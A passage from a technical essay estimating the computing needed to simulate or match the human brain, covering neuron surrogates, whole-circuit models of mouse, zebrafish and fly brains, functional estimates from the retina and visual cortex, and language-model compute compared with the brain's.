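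The network did badly on cells not in its training data. For two such cells, the error in spike counts rose to 53%, and the error in the time between spikes to 75%. All the tests used a constant current switched on and off, which is much simpler than the thousands of scattered inputs a cell receives in the brain.

A more cautious approach keeps some of the biophysics. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) combines a simplified neuron with a small trained network that calculates how hidden variables change over time. With moderately sized networks, the hybrid ran 6 to 10 times faster than a full model with 154 compartments. The advantage shrank with larger networks because they took longer to evaluate.

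### Errors in connected networks

In a simulation of connected neurons, a surrogate's errors affect the inputs to other neurons and may eventually return to the surrogate that made them. Good results on isolated cells don't show whether these errors stay small.

In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022) trained networks to predict a neuron's next voltage from the previous 64 milliseconds of voltage and synaptic input, then fed each prediction back in as input for the next step. Of the five designs they tested, only one, which combined convolutional layers with an LSTM, could produce spikes properly. The other four settled near the average voltage.

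The successful design stayed accurate throughout a 25-second run. When imitating a point neuron, it reproduced 91% of the real spikes and added about 17 false spikes for every 100 real ones (84% of the spikes it produced were real). With synapse strengths that were not in its training data, it added about 40 false spikes for every 100 real ones.

The group also built a surrogate of the same type of layer 5 cell that Beniaguev used, and connected many copies into a circuit to study Rett syndrome, a neurological disorder, by trying many combinations of settings. Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, report that the method was no faster than ordinary simulators for one neuron, but over 10,000 times faster for some large networks of similar cells. This fits the explanation that much of the gain comes from the hardware, because when thousands of cells share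 the same trained weights, the processor can read the weights once and use them for every cell. Davison and Appukuttan also note that the trade-off between speed and accuracy needs further study.

*Time Without Timesteps* (2026) gives a clearer example of errors building up. It tested a surrogate of a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron with a synapse onto itself. The program guessed the neuron's whole output at once instead of advancing step by step, then fed the output back as input repeatedly until the input and output agreed. With the exact equations in place of the surrogate, the error was about 1.9%, so most of the larger error with the surrogate came from the surrogate itself. At the strongest feedback, the calculation never settled. A surrogate of a simple oscillator was about as accurate in isolation but caused fewer problems in a loop.

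Exact agreement may be unrealistic for any model. Carlsmith cites a simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman in which changing one spike out of millions completely reorganized the network's firing within half a second. A surrogate that adds 17 false spikes for every 100 real ones can't match the original spike by spike for long. It might still produce the right firing rates and behavior, which would be enough for task matching and perhaps for some kinds of emulation. None of these tests was done at anything near the scale of a brain.

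### Fitting the equations by gradient descent

The surrogates of layer 5 cells and human neurons learned from compartmental models that researchers first had to fit to real cells. This fitting, which often takes more computing than any other step, means finding channel strengths that make the model respond as the cell did in recordings. The usual method imitates evolution by simulating many random variants, keeping the best, altering them, and repeating this for hundreds of generations. Ghafourpour, Duruisseaux and colleagues put the computing time at about 600,000 processor-core hours for one neuron, which is more than a year on a machine with 64 cores.

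Differentiable simulators offer a faster way to fit a neuron model's parameters. The best known is Jaxley, which Michael Deistler and colleagues published in 2025. These simulators calculate the neuron's response and the gradient, which describes how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, simulates again, and repeats. Programmers train artificial neural networks in the same way.

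To get the gradient, the simulator starts from an error, such as the model firing too late, and works backwards through the run. The voltage and channels at each step depend on their values one step earlier through simple arithmetic with a known slope. The program multiplies these slopes together back to the start and adds up each parameter's total effect on the error. For a model with 1,000 unknown parameters, changing them one at a time would take 1,001 simulations. A single backward pass gives all 1,000 slopes and takes about as much computing as a few simulations.

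The backward pass needs the neuron's state at every time step. With 639 compartments, 13 variables in each and steps of 0.025 milliseconds, one second of activity produces about 330 million numbers, which take up 1.3 gigabytes of memory. The program can instead save only every 200th state and recalculate the others when it needs them. This cuts memory use to about 1% of that but requires roughly one extra simulation.

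Gradient descent can also get stuck. A slight change in a channel's strength may add or remove a whole spike, so the error can change much more than the gradient implies. The method may then settle on parameters that are better than similar ones but far from the best.

Whether this much computation per fitted neuron is practical depends on the goal. A model the size of a brain could reuse a few thousand fitted cells. Reproducing a particular brain might require fitting every neuron separately, and at 600,000 core hours each, 86 billion neurons would occupy all 11.2 million cores used in the CerebroSim run for about 500,000 years. Faster methods could shorten this greatly, but they wouldn't supply missing measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of ordinary activity are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, because many different settings produce the same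 activity. To choose between them, experimenters have to stimulate or silence neurons and see how the rest respond.

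## Models trained on recordings and wiring maps of whole circuits

Fitting a brain model one neuron at a time takes an enormous amount of computing. Researchers can instead train one model on a whole circuit. Some groups record thousands of neurons while an animal watches a screen, then train a neural network to predict the activity without using information about how the neurons connect. Others start from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and train only the properties the map doesn't specify. Both approaches shift much of the work from running a model to collecting data and training.

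### Predicting activity in a mouse's visual cortex

For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. The neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. A microscope measured the glow six or seven times a second, and software estimated spiking from it.

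The group's network uses eye tracking to estimate the image that reaches the mouse's retina, and it summarizes the animal's running speed and pupil size. A large shared core turns this information into 512 features at each location in the scene. For each neuron, the network then selects one location and computes a weighted sum of the features there, using 512 weights specific to that neuron.

A foundation model is a network trained on so much varied data that it needs little more to adapt to new cases. To make one, the group trained the core of a network on over 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, froze it, and fitted only the remaining parts to new mice. The score was the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings. With the frozen core, less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse gave a median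 score above 0.65, while networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than 60 minutes to reach that score.

The model also predicted responses to stimuli absent from its training data, such as moving dots and drifting striped patches. For the patches, it scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of ordinary video, while the single-mouse networks needed over an hour of video to do the same. The model's weights also contained some information about anatomy, since a simple classifier could use them to sort neurons into 11 cell types with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance.

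A score of 0.65 is good for this field, but squaring it gives 0.42, so the model accounts for about 42% of the variation that a perfect model could predict. It also covers only about 10,000 neurons in each new mouse, or one in 7,000 of the animal's total. The model neurons depend only on the core and don't affect each other, so deleting half of them would leave the predictions for the rest unchanged. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the model is a simulation of the visual cortex rather than an emulation.

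Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes work on larger networks of this kind, which have about a billion parameters and are trained on neural activity, visual input and behavior together. Andreas Tolias, one of the mouse model's senior researchers, leads the work.

### Forecasting a fish's brain

The larval zebrafish is transparent, which makes it the only vertebrate whose brain researchers can record almost whole, cell by cell. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test built from one such recording. For about two hours, a six-day-old fish watched nine kinds of moving or flashing patterns while a microscope imaged 71,721 of its neurons every 0.914 seconds. A model receives the last 4 or 256 images and forecasts the next 32, which cover about half a minute. Its error is the average difference between the predicted and recorded brightness of each neuron.

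Most models beat a forecast that repeated each neuron's recent average. A forecast that used each neuron's usual response to the current pattern was much harder to beat. Among models that saw 4 images, only 53 of 120 runs beat it at the end of the half minute.

With 4 images, the best model was a network with 18 million weights that forecasts the three-dimensional video itself. Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* that its error one step ahead was about 8% lower than that of the best model working from each neuron's brightness alone. With 256 images, most of this advantage disappeared, and a model that used only each neuron's own past, ignoring the other 71,720, did about as well.

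This result is odd because neurons in a brain constantly drive each other. Immer's group also trained the video network after randomly reassigning the neurons' activity to different cells, and the error rose by only about 2%, from 0.0267 to 0.0272. A low error on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured how the neurons interact. Part of the reason may be that signals pass between neurons in milliseconds, so most of the interaction is over before the microscope takes its next image.

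Unlike in the mouse, data from other animals didn't help. Training first on eight other fish gave an error of 0.02591, slightly worse than the 0.02573 without them. Adding 14% more data from the same fish reduced the error to 0.02534. Immer and colleagues suspect that signal and noise levels differ between fish. Another possible reason is that the mouse network mainly shares a description of the video, which is the same for every mouse, whereas the fish network must learn the layout of one brain.

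Nobody knows how low the error could go, because some of the brain's activity is random. Results from different tests are also hard to combine. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an error below 0.02 when predicting one step ahead, but that error is for estimated spike probabilities instead of brightness, so it isn't comparable with the ZAPBench figures.

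### Starting from the wiring

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fruit fly brain that involved almost no fitting. They gave each of about 140,000 neurons the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation and took the connections from the connectome, including whether each one excites or inhibits. The Sandia group later ran this network on Loihi 2 chips.

According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Berkeley group tested the fly model by feeding simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons and letting the activity spread. The firing rates and rhythms matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced aspects of feeding and grooming. But most of the virtual brain was silent during the tests, and the model doesn't fly, court or learn. Its success suggests that for some short reflexes, the wiring matters more than the details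 of each cell.

A connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong they are or how quickly the receiving cell responds. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues learned these missing values for a model of the fly's motion-vision pathways with about 45,000 neurons of 64 types. They assumed that all cells of a type share the same properties, which left only 734 numbers to learn. Without using any recordings of neurons, they adjusted these numbers by gradient descent until the network could estimate motion in video clips. The model's responses then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

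This is strong evidence that a wiring map and a task can together replace many recordings of neural activity. The result may be hard to repeat elsewhere, though. The fly's visual system consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns, so one learned value applies in many places, and the model's builders knew what the circuit was for. Most of the human brain lacks this repetition, and researchers don't know what most of its circuits are for.

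### What these models cost to run and train

These groups mainly compared accuracy, but their published designs allow rough operation counts. The fish video network does most of its arithmetic on an image of 10.6 million points. Three blocks of layers at this resolution each do about 885,000 multiplications and as many additions per point, or 5.6 × 10^13 FLOPs in all. Layers at other resolutions bring the total to about 10^14 FLOPs for each predicted image, which covers 0.914 seconds of brain activity.

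At the other extreme, the simplest ZAPBench model multiplies a neuron's last 4 values by a table of 128 weights to predict the next 32. This takes about 256 FLOPs per neuron for half a minute of activity. The table below compares both models with point neurons, using the operation counts from Izhikevich.

| Model of 71,721 neurons | FLOP/s for the brain in real time | FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|---|
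| Linear forecast from 4 images | 6 × 10^5 | 9 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire, without synapses | 2.9 × 10^8 | 4,000 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, without synapses | 8.6 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^6 |
| Video network | 1.1 × 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^9 |

The two middle rows are only for comparison. A biophysical model of this particular fish requires its connectome, which specialists were still proofreading when the benchmark came out.

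The two learned models differ by a factor of over 100 million in how much computing they take to run, so the amount evidently doesn't depend on whether a model was learned from data. The linear forecast takes little computing because it predicts one blurred value per second and no spikes, while the video network processes about 150 image points for every neuron. Much of the video network's arithmetic is probably unnecessary, because Immer's group got the same accuracy after giving all the points within a cell the same brightness. Neither figure is much help in estimating how much computing a fish's brain does.

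In the mouse model, the weights specific to each neuron require about 1,000 FLOPs per video frame, or 31,000 FLOP/s at 30 frames per second. The core requires additional computation, but all the neurons share it, so the amount per neuron falls as the model covers more of them.

Training a model takes far more computing than running it briefly. The mouse network went through 102,400 training steps, each with five clips of 2.33 seconds, or about 14 days of video in total. Working backwards through a network to adjust its weights typically takes about twice as much arithmetic as running it forwards, so the training took as much computing as simulating 41 days of activity. By the same estimate, 500,000 training steps of the fish network took 1.5 × 10^20 FLOPs, enough to simulate 16 days of activity, although the recording lasted only two hours. Most of the training runs used 16 high-end GPUs,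 and finding a good design took many runs.

### Many circuits fit the same recording

Suppose neuron B always fires just after neuron A. A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both, with a longer delay to B. Both cases would produce the same recording if the experimenter only watched. Silencing A would tell them apart, because B would stop firing in the first case and continue in the second.

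The fish recording shows how large this problem becomes in a whole brain. Take the simplest model in which neurons interact:

x(t + 1) = W × x(t)

Here x(t) is the list of all the neurons' activities at step t, and W is a table of how strongly each neuron affects every other. Each neuron has 71,721 unknown incoming weights, but the recording's 7,879 images give only 7,878 equations for finding them. Because there are about nine times as many unknowns as equations, infinitely many versions of W typically reproduce the recording exactly, and these versions can predict completely different effects of silencing a neuron.

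A connectome helps because it sets most of these weights to zero. If it showed that a neuron had 500 inputs, 7,878 equations would be enough in principle to find their weights. They might not be enough in practice, because the activity of neurons that respond to the same pattern rises and falls together, and the patterns repeat. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a forecasting program for this fish that has no wiring map and instead learns a correction for the whole brain. Many different corrections would presumably fit equally well.

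Experimenters can choose between such models by switching neurons on or off with optogenetics, which makes chosen cells sensitive to light. Zanichelli and colleagues mention proposals to do this systematically for the entire nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*.

A model that has found the wrong mechanism may still predict well until conditions change. One ZAPBench model, TiDE, used information about what the fish was seeing, but it did poorly on the one kind of pattern that Lueckmann and colleagues had kept out of the training data, because it had never learned what that information meant. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives an example from outside neuroscience, in which a network trained on simulated orbits predicted the planets' movements but failed to uncover the laws behind them. Thomas Serre of Brown University says in The Brown Daily Herald's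 *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that accurate predictions don't show that a model's mechanisms match the brain's.

Researchers can use the model to predict how a mouse's neurons would respond to another nature video without knowing the model's mechanism, but they would need to know the mechanism to emulate the mouse.

### Human brains

Nobody has recorded a human brain neuron by neuron, so models of whole human brains learn from much coarser signals. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) presents TRIBE v2, Meta's model trained on over 1,000 hours of functional MRI from 720 people. It predicts brain responses to new videos, sounds and text several times more accurately than older linear models, including in people it wasn't trained on. However, the Digital Brain showed that matching functional MRI is easy.

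The Stanford Digital Brain Project, which began on November 2, 2026, aims to collect much more data per person. The team plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). It will combine a powerful type of functional MRI, which is slow but locates activity to within about a millimeter, with a helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields every millisecond but locates their sources imprecisely. The team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants, according to Chan (*University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, 2026).

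Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes the "super-resolution modeling hypothesis", that a model trained to match both kinds of scan and people's behavior will describe brain activity in finer detail than either scan does, rivaling what electrodes inside the brain could record. This is plausible for groups of neurons, since each kind of scan supplies information the other lacks, but much less plausible for single cells. A cubic millimeter of human brain contains about 70,000 neurons on average, and many firing patterns among them would produce the same blood flow and magnetic field. Matching behavior too would rule out some of these patterns, but far too few to leave only one.

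The Transmitter notes that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful. Daniel Yamins, a member of the team, told Chan that he wants to use the model to learn where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy. Passive scans are a poor guide to that because many models can fit the same data, so the model will need testing against real interventions.

Neuroscientists disagree about this approach. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that brain models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. In a published exchange that November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether an explanation requires modeling the body too. The mouse results partly support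 the teams' bet, since most of that model's improvement over earlier ones came from more data, but the fish results suggest that data from other brains may not help.

### Is data really the main barrier?

Zanichelli and colleagues argue that the shortage of data limits brain emulation more fundamentally than hardware does. Schons, who co-wrote that report, makes the same case in his essay. The claim applies to emulation, not to running a brain-size simulation or matching the brain's performance on tasks.

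For small animals, a lack of recordings clearly limits simulation more than computing power does. Schons estimates that a single 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the worm C. elegans has only 302. Yet the best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons when it is held still, and less than a third when it moves freely, because its head swings too fast for the tracking software.

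Recording a whole human brain is much further from being achieved than simulating one with simple neurons. Schons calculates that recording every neuron 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements per second. The largest optical recordings cover about a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 860,000 times fewer measurements. They also require genetically altered neurons and reach only a few millimeters of tissue. Lu's network of 86 billion point neurons ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

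Wiring data is closer to being affordable. In 2023, a Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Schons thinks newer methods could map one in about five years for $100 million. At the same cost per neuron, a human connectome would cost about $120 billion, and probably more, because human neurons are larger. If wiring maps become affordable, researchers will have complete wiring long before they have complete recordings, and they will need a way to infer what neurons do from their structure. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. Solving it would greatly reduce the need for recordings.

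Hardware is more likely to be a barrier if neurons must be simulated in more detail. At the rate measured in the mouse cortex simulation, simulating a whole human brain with compartmental neurons in real time would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 80,000 times less. That gap is still smaller than the one for recordings, but no longer much smaller.

Training would also need far more computing than a single run. If a network like Lu's needed as much training as the mouse model, equivalent to simulating 41 days of activity, training would take more than seven years at the fastest speed his group achieved. This estimate ignores the extra memory needed to work backwards through the run, and assumes that the first attempt succeeds. With a complete set of human brain data, hardware would therefore soon become a serious limit again.

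## AI systems that do the same tasks without simulating a brain

The models described so far copy something about the brain, such as its wiring, its cells or its recorded activity. A machine built only to do the same tasks doesn't need to copy any of this, and its computing power is easy to measure. In what Carlsmith calls the functional method of estimating the brain's computing power, you measure the FLOP/s of a machine that does the job of some part of the brain, then multiply by how many times bigger the whole brain is than that part. The estimate is reliable only if the machine really does the part's job and the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as that part does.

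### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec applied this method to the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its job unusually well. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), he describes about a million output cells, each signaling edges or movement in its own patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second. Matching it would therefore take

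1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that the brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he multiplied his computing estimate for the retina by that number and got 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

This assumes that a cubic centimeter of brain does as much useful computing as a cubic centimeter of retina. He thought the retina might do more than average, because vision is so important that evolution would have packed its cells tightly. But the retina learns less than the rest of the brain and has fewer feedback loops, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Anders Sandberg objected to using volume and preferred to count neurons.

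The table shows how much the choice matters, using ratios that Carlsmith collected. The last column starts from a neural network that predicts the spikes of retinal cells.

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | Whole brain, from 10^9 instructions per second | Whole brain, from 10^13 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 times | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 times | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 |
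| Volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 times | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 |

The network in the last column, from 2019, was trained on the responses of salamander retinal output cells to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at over 0.7, and variability in those responses limits the correlation to about 0.8. The network needs roughly 10^7 FLOP/s per cell if 2,500 cells share it, or 10^13 FLOP/s for a million cells. A similar network for primate cells would need about 10^14 FLOP/s. These two totals are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's estimate for the same tissue.

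Some of the gap comes from retinal functions that Moravec left out, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, signaling when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusting to huge changes in brightness. But Carlsmith doubts that these functions alone could increase the computing required by so much. Another likely reason is that the networks had to predict when particular cells fire, while a robot only has to detect edges.

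Because of the same difference, the computing power of AI systems is evidence of how much is needed to match the brain's abilities, but not of how much is needed to emulate it. A computer multiplies two 32-bit numbers with a single operation. Someone who does it in their head uses an enormous number of spikes, and an emulation of that person would have to reproduce those spikes, or at least their causes and effects, to get the answer in the same way. A better multiplication program doesn't reduce the computation that the emulation needs. Moravec meant his total for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It allows about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.

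### Scaling up from the visual cortex

Carlsmith applied the method to the visual cortex, using programs that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. One such program, EfficientNet-B2, includes the right label among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person does. It uses about 10^9 FLOPs per image. People can recognize about ten images per second, so matching their speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s.

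There is some evidence that these programs and the visual cortex do similar things. In a 2019 experiment on monkeys, a model built from a network trained only to classify images accounted for 51.6% of the explainable variation in the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex. A network trained directly on the recordings did no better, at 49.8%.

To get from 10^10 to the whole brain, Carlsmith needed two more numbers. One is the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes to this kind of classification. The other is how much more computing a classifier would need to be as good as a person in every respect, since the programs cope badly with unusual photographs and people know far more than 1,000 categories. His middle guesses were 1% of the visual cortex and 100 times the computing. He put the visual cortex at 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so 1% of its capacity is 0.01% to 0.1%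 of the brain's. With the larger share, the estimate is

10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s

and with the smaller one it is 10^16. His low guesses give 10^13 to 10^14, and his high ones 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

The agreement with the 10^15 from the counting method is weak evidence, because Carlsmith admits that he largely made up both numbers. It isn't clear that the first number is meaningful. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex has no separate region for naming objects, and it also judges depth, fills in missing motion, and keeps learning. In mice, the animal's own movements also affect activity there. Choosing a different task would change the answer a great deal too. A program that locates every object in a picture used about 300 times as many FLOPs per image as EfficientNet-B2.

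Other estimates start from different abilities. Eric Drexler used speech recognition and translation to estimate 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain, and Ray Kurzweil used sound localization to estimate 10^14. Each had to guess what share of the brain the task occupies, and their guesses ranged from 0.1% to 1%.

### What it takes to run a language model

Language models do many kinds of work, so there is less need to estimate computing needs by scaling up from one small part of the brain. If a model does a task as well as a person, the computing power it used is enough for that task, regardless of how much of the brain the person used.

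A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it takes about 2 FLOPs per active parameter. In many current models, only some of the parameters are active for any one token, because the network contains many alternative blocks of weights and chooses a few each time. A model with 40 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens per second therefore uses

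2 × 40 × 10^9 × 50 = 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s

GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026 with its weights open to anyone, is almost exactly this size, with 744 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active. Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot AI released a month earlier, has about a trillion parameters but only 32 billion active ones, so running it takes slightly less computing power, 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

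These figures are about 0.3% to 0.4% of 10^15 FLOP/s. Fifty tokens per second is about 15 times as fast as people talk, so at the speed of speech GLM-5 would need less than 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The functional method would get from 4 × 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s only if everything the model does occupied just 0.4% of the brain. This seems too small a share for reading, writing, programming and mathematics together, though nobody has a good way to measure it.

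The simple formula leaves out several things that can increase the computing a great deal. One is the length of the text the model is working on, called its context. To write each new token, a standard transformer compares it with every earlier one, in every layer. This takes about 4 FLOPs for each layer, each earlier token, and each number in the lists that the layer compares. Suppose a model has 60 layers and these lists contain 8,000 numbers. With a context of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the comparisons take

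4 × 60 × 8,000 × 100,000 = 1.9 × 10^11 FLOPs per token

which is more than twice the 8 × 10^10 that the parameters take. With a million tokens, they take 24 times as much as the parameters.

People who want better answers can also run a model many times in parallel and pick the best result. The table combines parallel runs with long contexts for a model with 40 billion active parameters and the layers just described.

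| How the model runs, at 50 tokens per second | FLOP/s | Compared with 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, short context | 4 × 10^12 | 0.4% |
| One copy, 100,000 tokens of context | 1.4 × 10^13 | 1.4% |
| One copy, a million tokens of context | 1.0 × 10^14 | 10% |
| 100 copies, short context | 4 × 10^14 | 40% |
| 100 copies, 100,000 tokens of context each | 1.4 × 10^15 | 140% |

A heavily used model can therefore need as much computing power as the brain does by the counting method's estimate. The figures for long contexts are probably too high for the newest designs. GLM-5, for example, compares each new token with only a selected part of the context, which removes most of the extra work that a long context adds.

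Hidden reasoning also increases the total computing required. Many models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and each takes as much computing as a visible token. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer does about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOPs. At 50 tokens per second, this takes nearly seven minutes, so the model may be slower than a person even though its FLOP/s stay the same. To finish in one minute, it would have to write about 340 tokens per second, which takes 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, still far below 10^15.

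Memory matters here, as it does for brain simulations. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5 takes up 0.74 terabytes, compared with about 800 terabytes for a simple network with 10^14 synapses. To serve one user, the hardware has to read the 40 billion active parameters from memory for every token, which requires a bandwidth of about 2 terabytes per second. Companies reduce the reading per token by serving many users at once, so that each read of the parameters produces tokens for several users.

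### What the models can and cannot do

These models are evidence about the brain only if they do the work well. The Remote Labor Index, one of the most demanding tests of whole pieces of work, gives AI systems real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Its score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), published in November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

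The best public system now matches professionals on about two projects in five. The projects are all remote work, so the score doesn't measure performance in jobs like nursing or plumbing. On some intellectual tasks, the same model is well beyond most experts. Anthropic reports that during testing, the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

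Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude Fable 5.2, but the model's price gives a rough upper limit on the computing it uses. A million output tokens cost $40. If a processor capable of 10^15 FLOP/s rents for $3 an hour, the price of one token pays for 0.048 seconds of its time, or at most 4.8 × 10^13 FLOPs. At 50 tokens per second, that is 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Unless Anthropic sells tokens far below cost, the true figure is probably several times lower, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data and the price also has to cover other expenses. This suggests that roughly 10^15 FLOP/s or less is enough for a substantial part of professional computer work.

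Models still make surprising mistakes in vision, the ability that Moravec and Carlsmith scaled up from to estimate the brain's computing power. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and closely related versions of each question.

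Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong, so models fail on them more often than in ordinary use. But other tests point to the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on questions about pictures and found that 53% came from misperceiving the image and only 5% from faulty abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. For 16% of the 2,876 items in *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight of the models first tested failed on all three tries. The best score for reading text in images was 45.3%.

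More computing power might not fix these errors. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. This may be because a model first converts an image into a limited set of numbers, and if that step leaves out the steam above a mug, later reasoning can't recover it. The fix could then be a more detailed conversion, which does take more computing power, or just better training.

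For the functional method, the errors mean that no one has yet measured how much computing full human vision takes. Carlsmith was right to allow for a classifier that needed 10 to 1,000 times more computing than EfficientNet-B2, but the 2026 tests don't show whether the true figure is in that range or, if it is, where.

### Training compared with a lifetime of learning

So far, the comparison has been between a trained model and an adult brain, both of which have already done most of their learning. During training, a model does about 6 FLOPs per active parameter for each token of text, 2 to make its prediction and 4 to work out how to change the weights. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about

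6 × 40 × 10^9 × 28.5 × 10^12 = 6.8 × 10^24 FLOPs

not counting later stages that teach a model to reason and use tools. One copy writing 50 tokens per second would need 54,000 years to do as many operations.

The computing used to train a model can be compared with what a brain does in its first 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain does 10^24 FLOPs in that time. This includes learning, which Carlsmith counted in his estimate of FLOP/s. Training GLM-5 took about seven times as much. The largest models take much more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which is 500 times as much as the brain. These ratios depend on the estimate for the brain, which is very uncertain. Grok 4's training took only five times as much as the brain if the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, and 50,000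 times as much if it does 10^13.

AI systems compare less well with people on data than on operations. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 350 million words in 32 years, or perhaps 470 million tokens. GLM-5's training text was about 60,000 times as long. There is a similar gap in games. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, played 4.9 million games in training, while a person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000.

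Some researchers think the comparison with a lifetime is unfair because a baby's brain is already the product of evolution, so training a network from random weights has to replace both what evolution built in and what a child learns. Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's, estimated in 2020 that the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history did about 10^41 FLOPs. If training had to repeat all of this, no foreseeable computer would be enough.

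The best argument for using a lifetime instead is how little information the genome holds. Its roughly 3 billion letters take up less than a gigabyte, while the strengths of 10^14 synapses take up about 59,000 gigabytes, so evolution can't have specified each strength individually. The genome is more like the program that sets up and trains a network than like the trained weights. People have to learn French or calculus, and children who grow up in another country learn its language as easily as the local children do.

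But a short program can be very hard to find. A foal can stand within hours of birth, and human babies may inherit drives and rules for learning that let them learn from so little data. Evolution would then explain the 60,000-fold gap in text, even though babies inherit no vocabulary. AI researchers do some of the work that evolution did when they design a network and choose how to train it, so the comparison should count their failed experiments on the machine's side. They only need to find a good design once, and then everyone can use it.

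Models that can do professional work took roughly 10^25 to 10^27 FLOPs to train, at least a hundred trillion times less than Cotra's figure for evolution. Evolution's total is a very poor guide to what training needs, because most of that computation went into keeping animals alive, and natural selection could only test whole animals, while gradient descent calculates a useful change to every weight from each batch of examples. The total for a single human lifetime at 10^15 FLOP/s is a closer guide, but most leading models have needed more than that, and they still lack some abilities that small children have.

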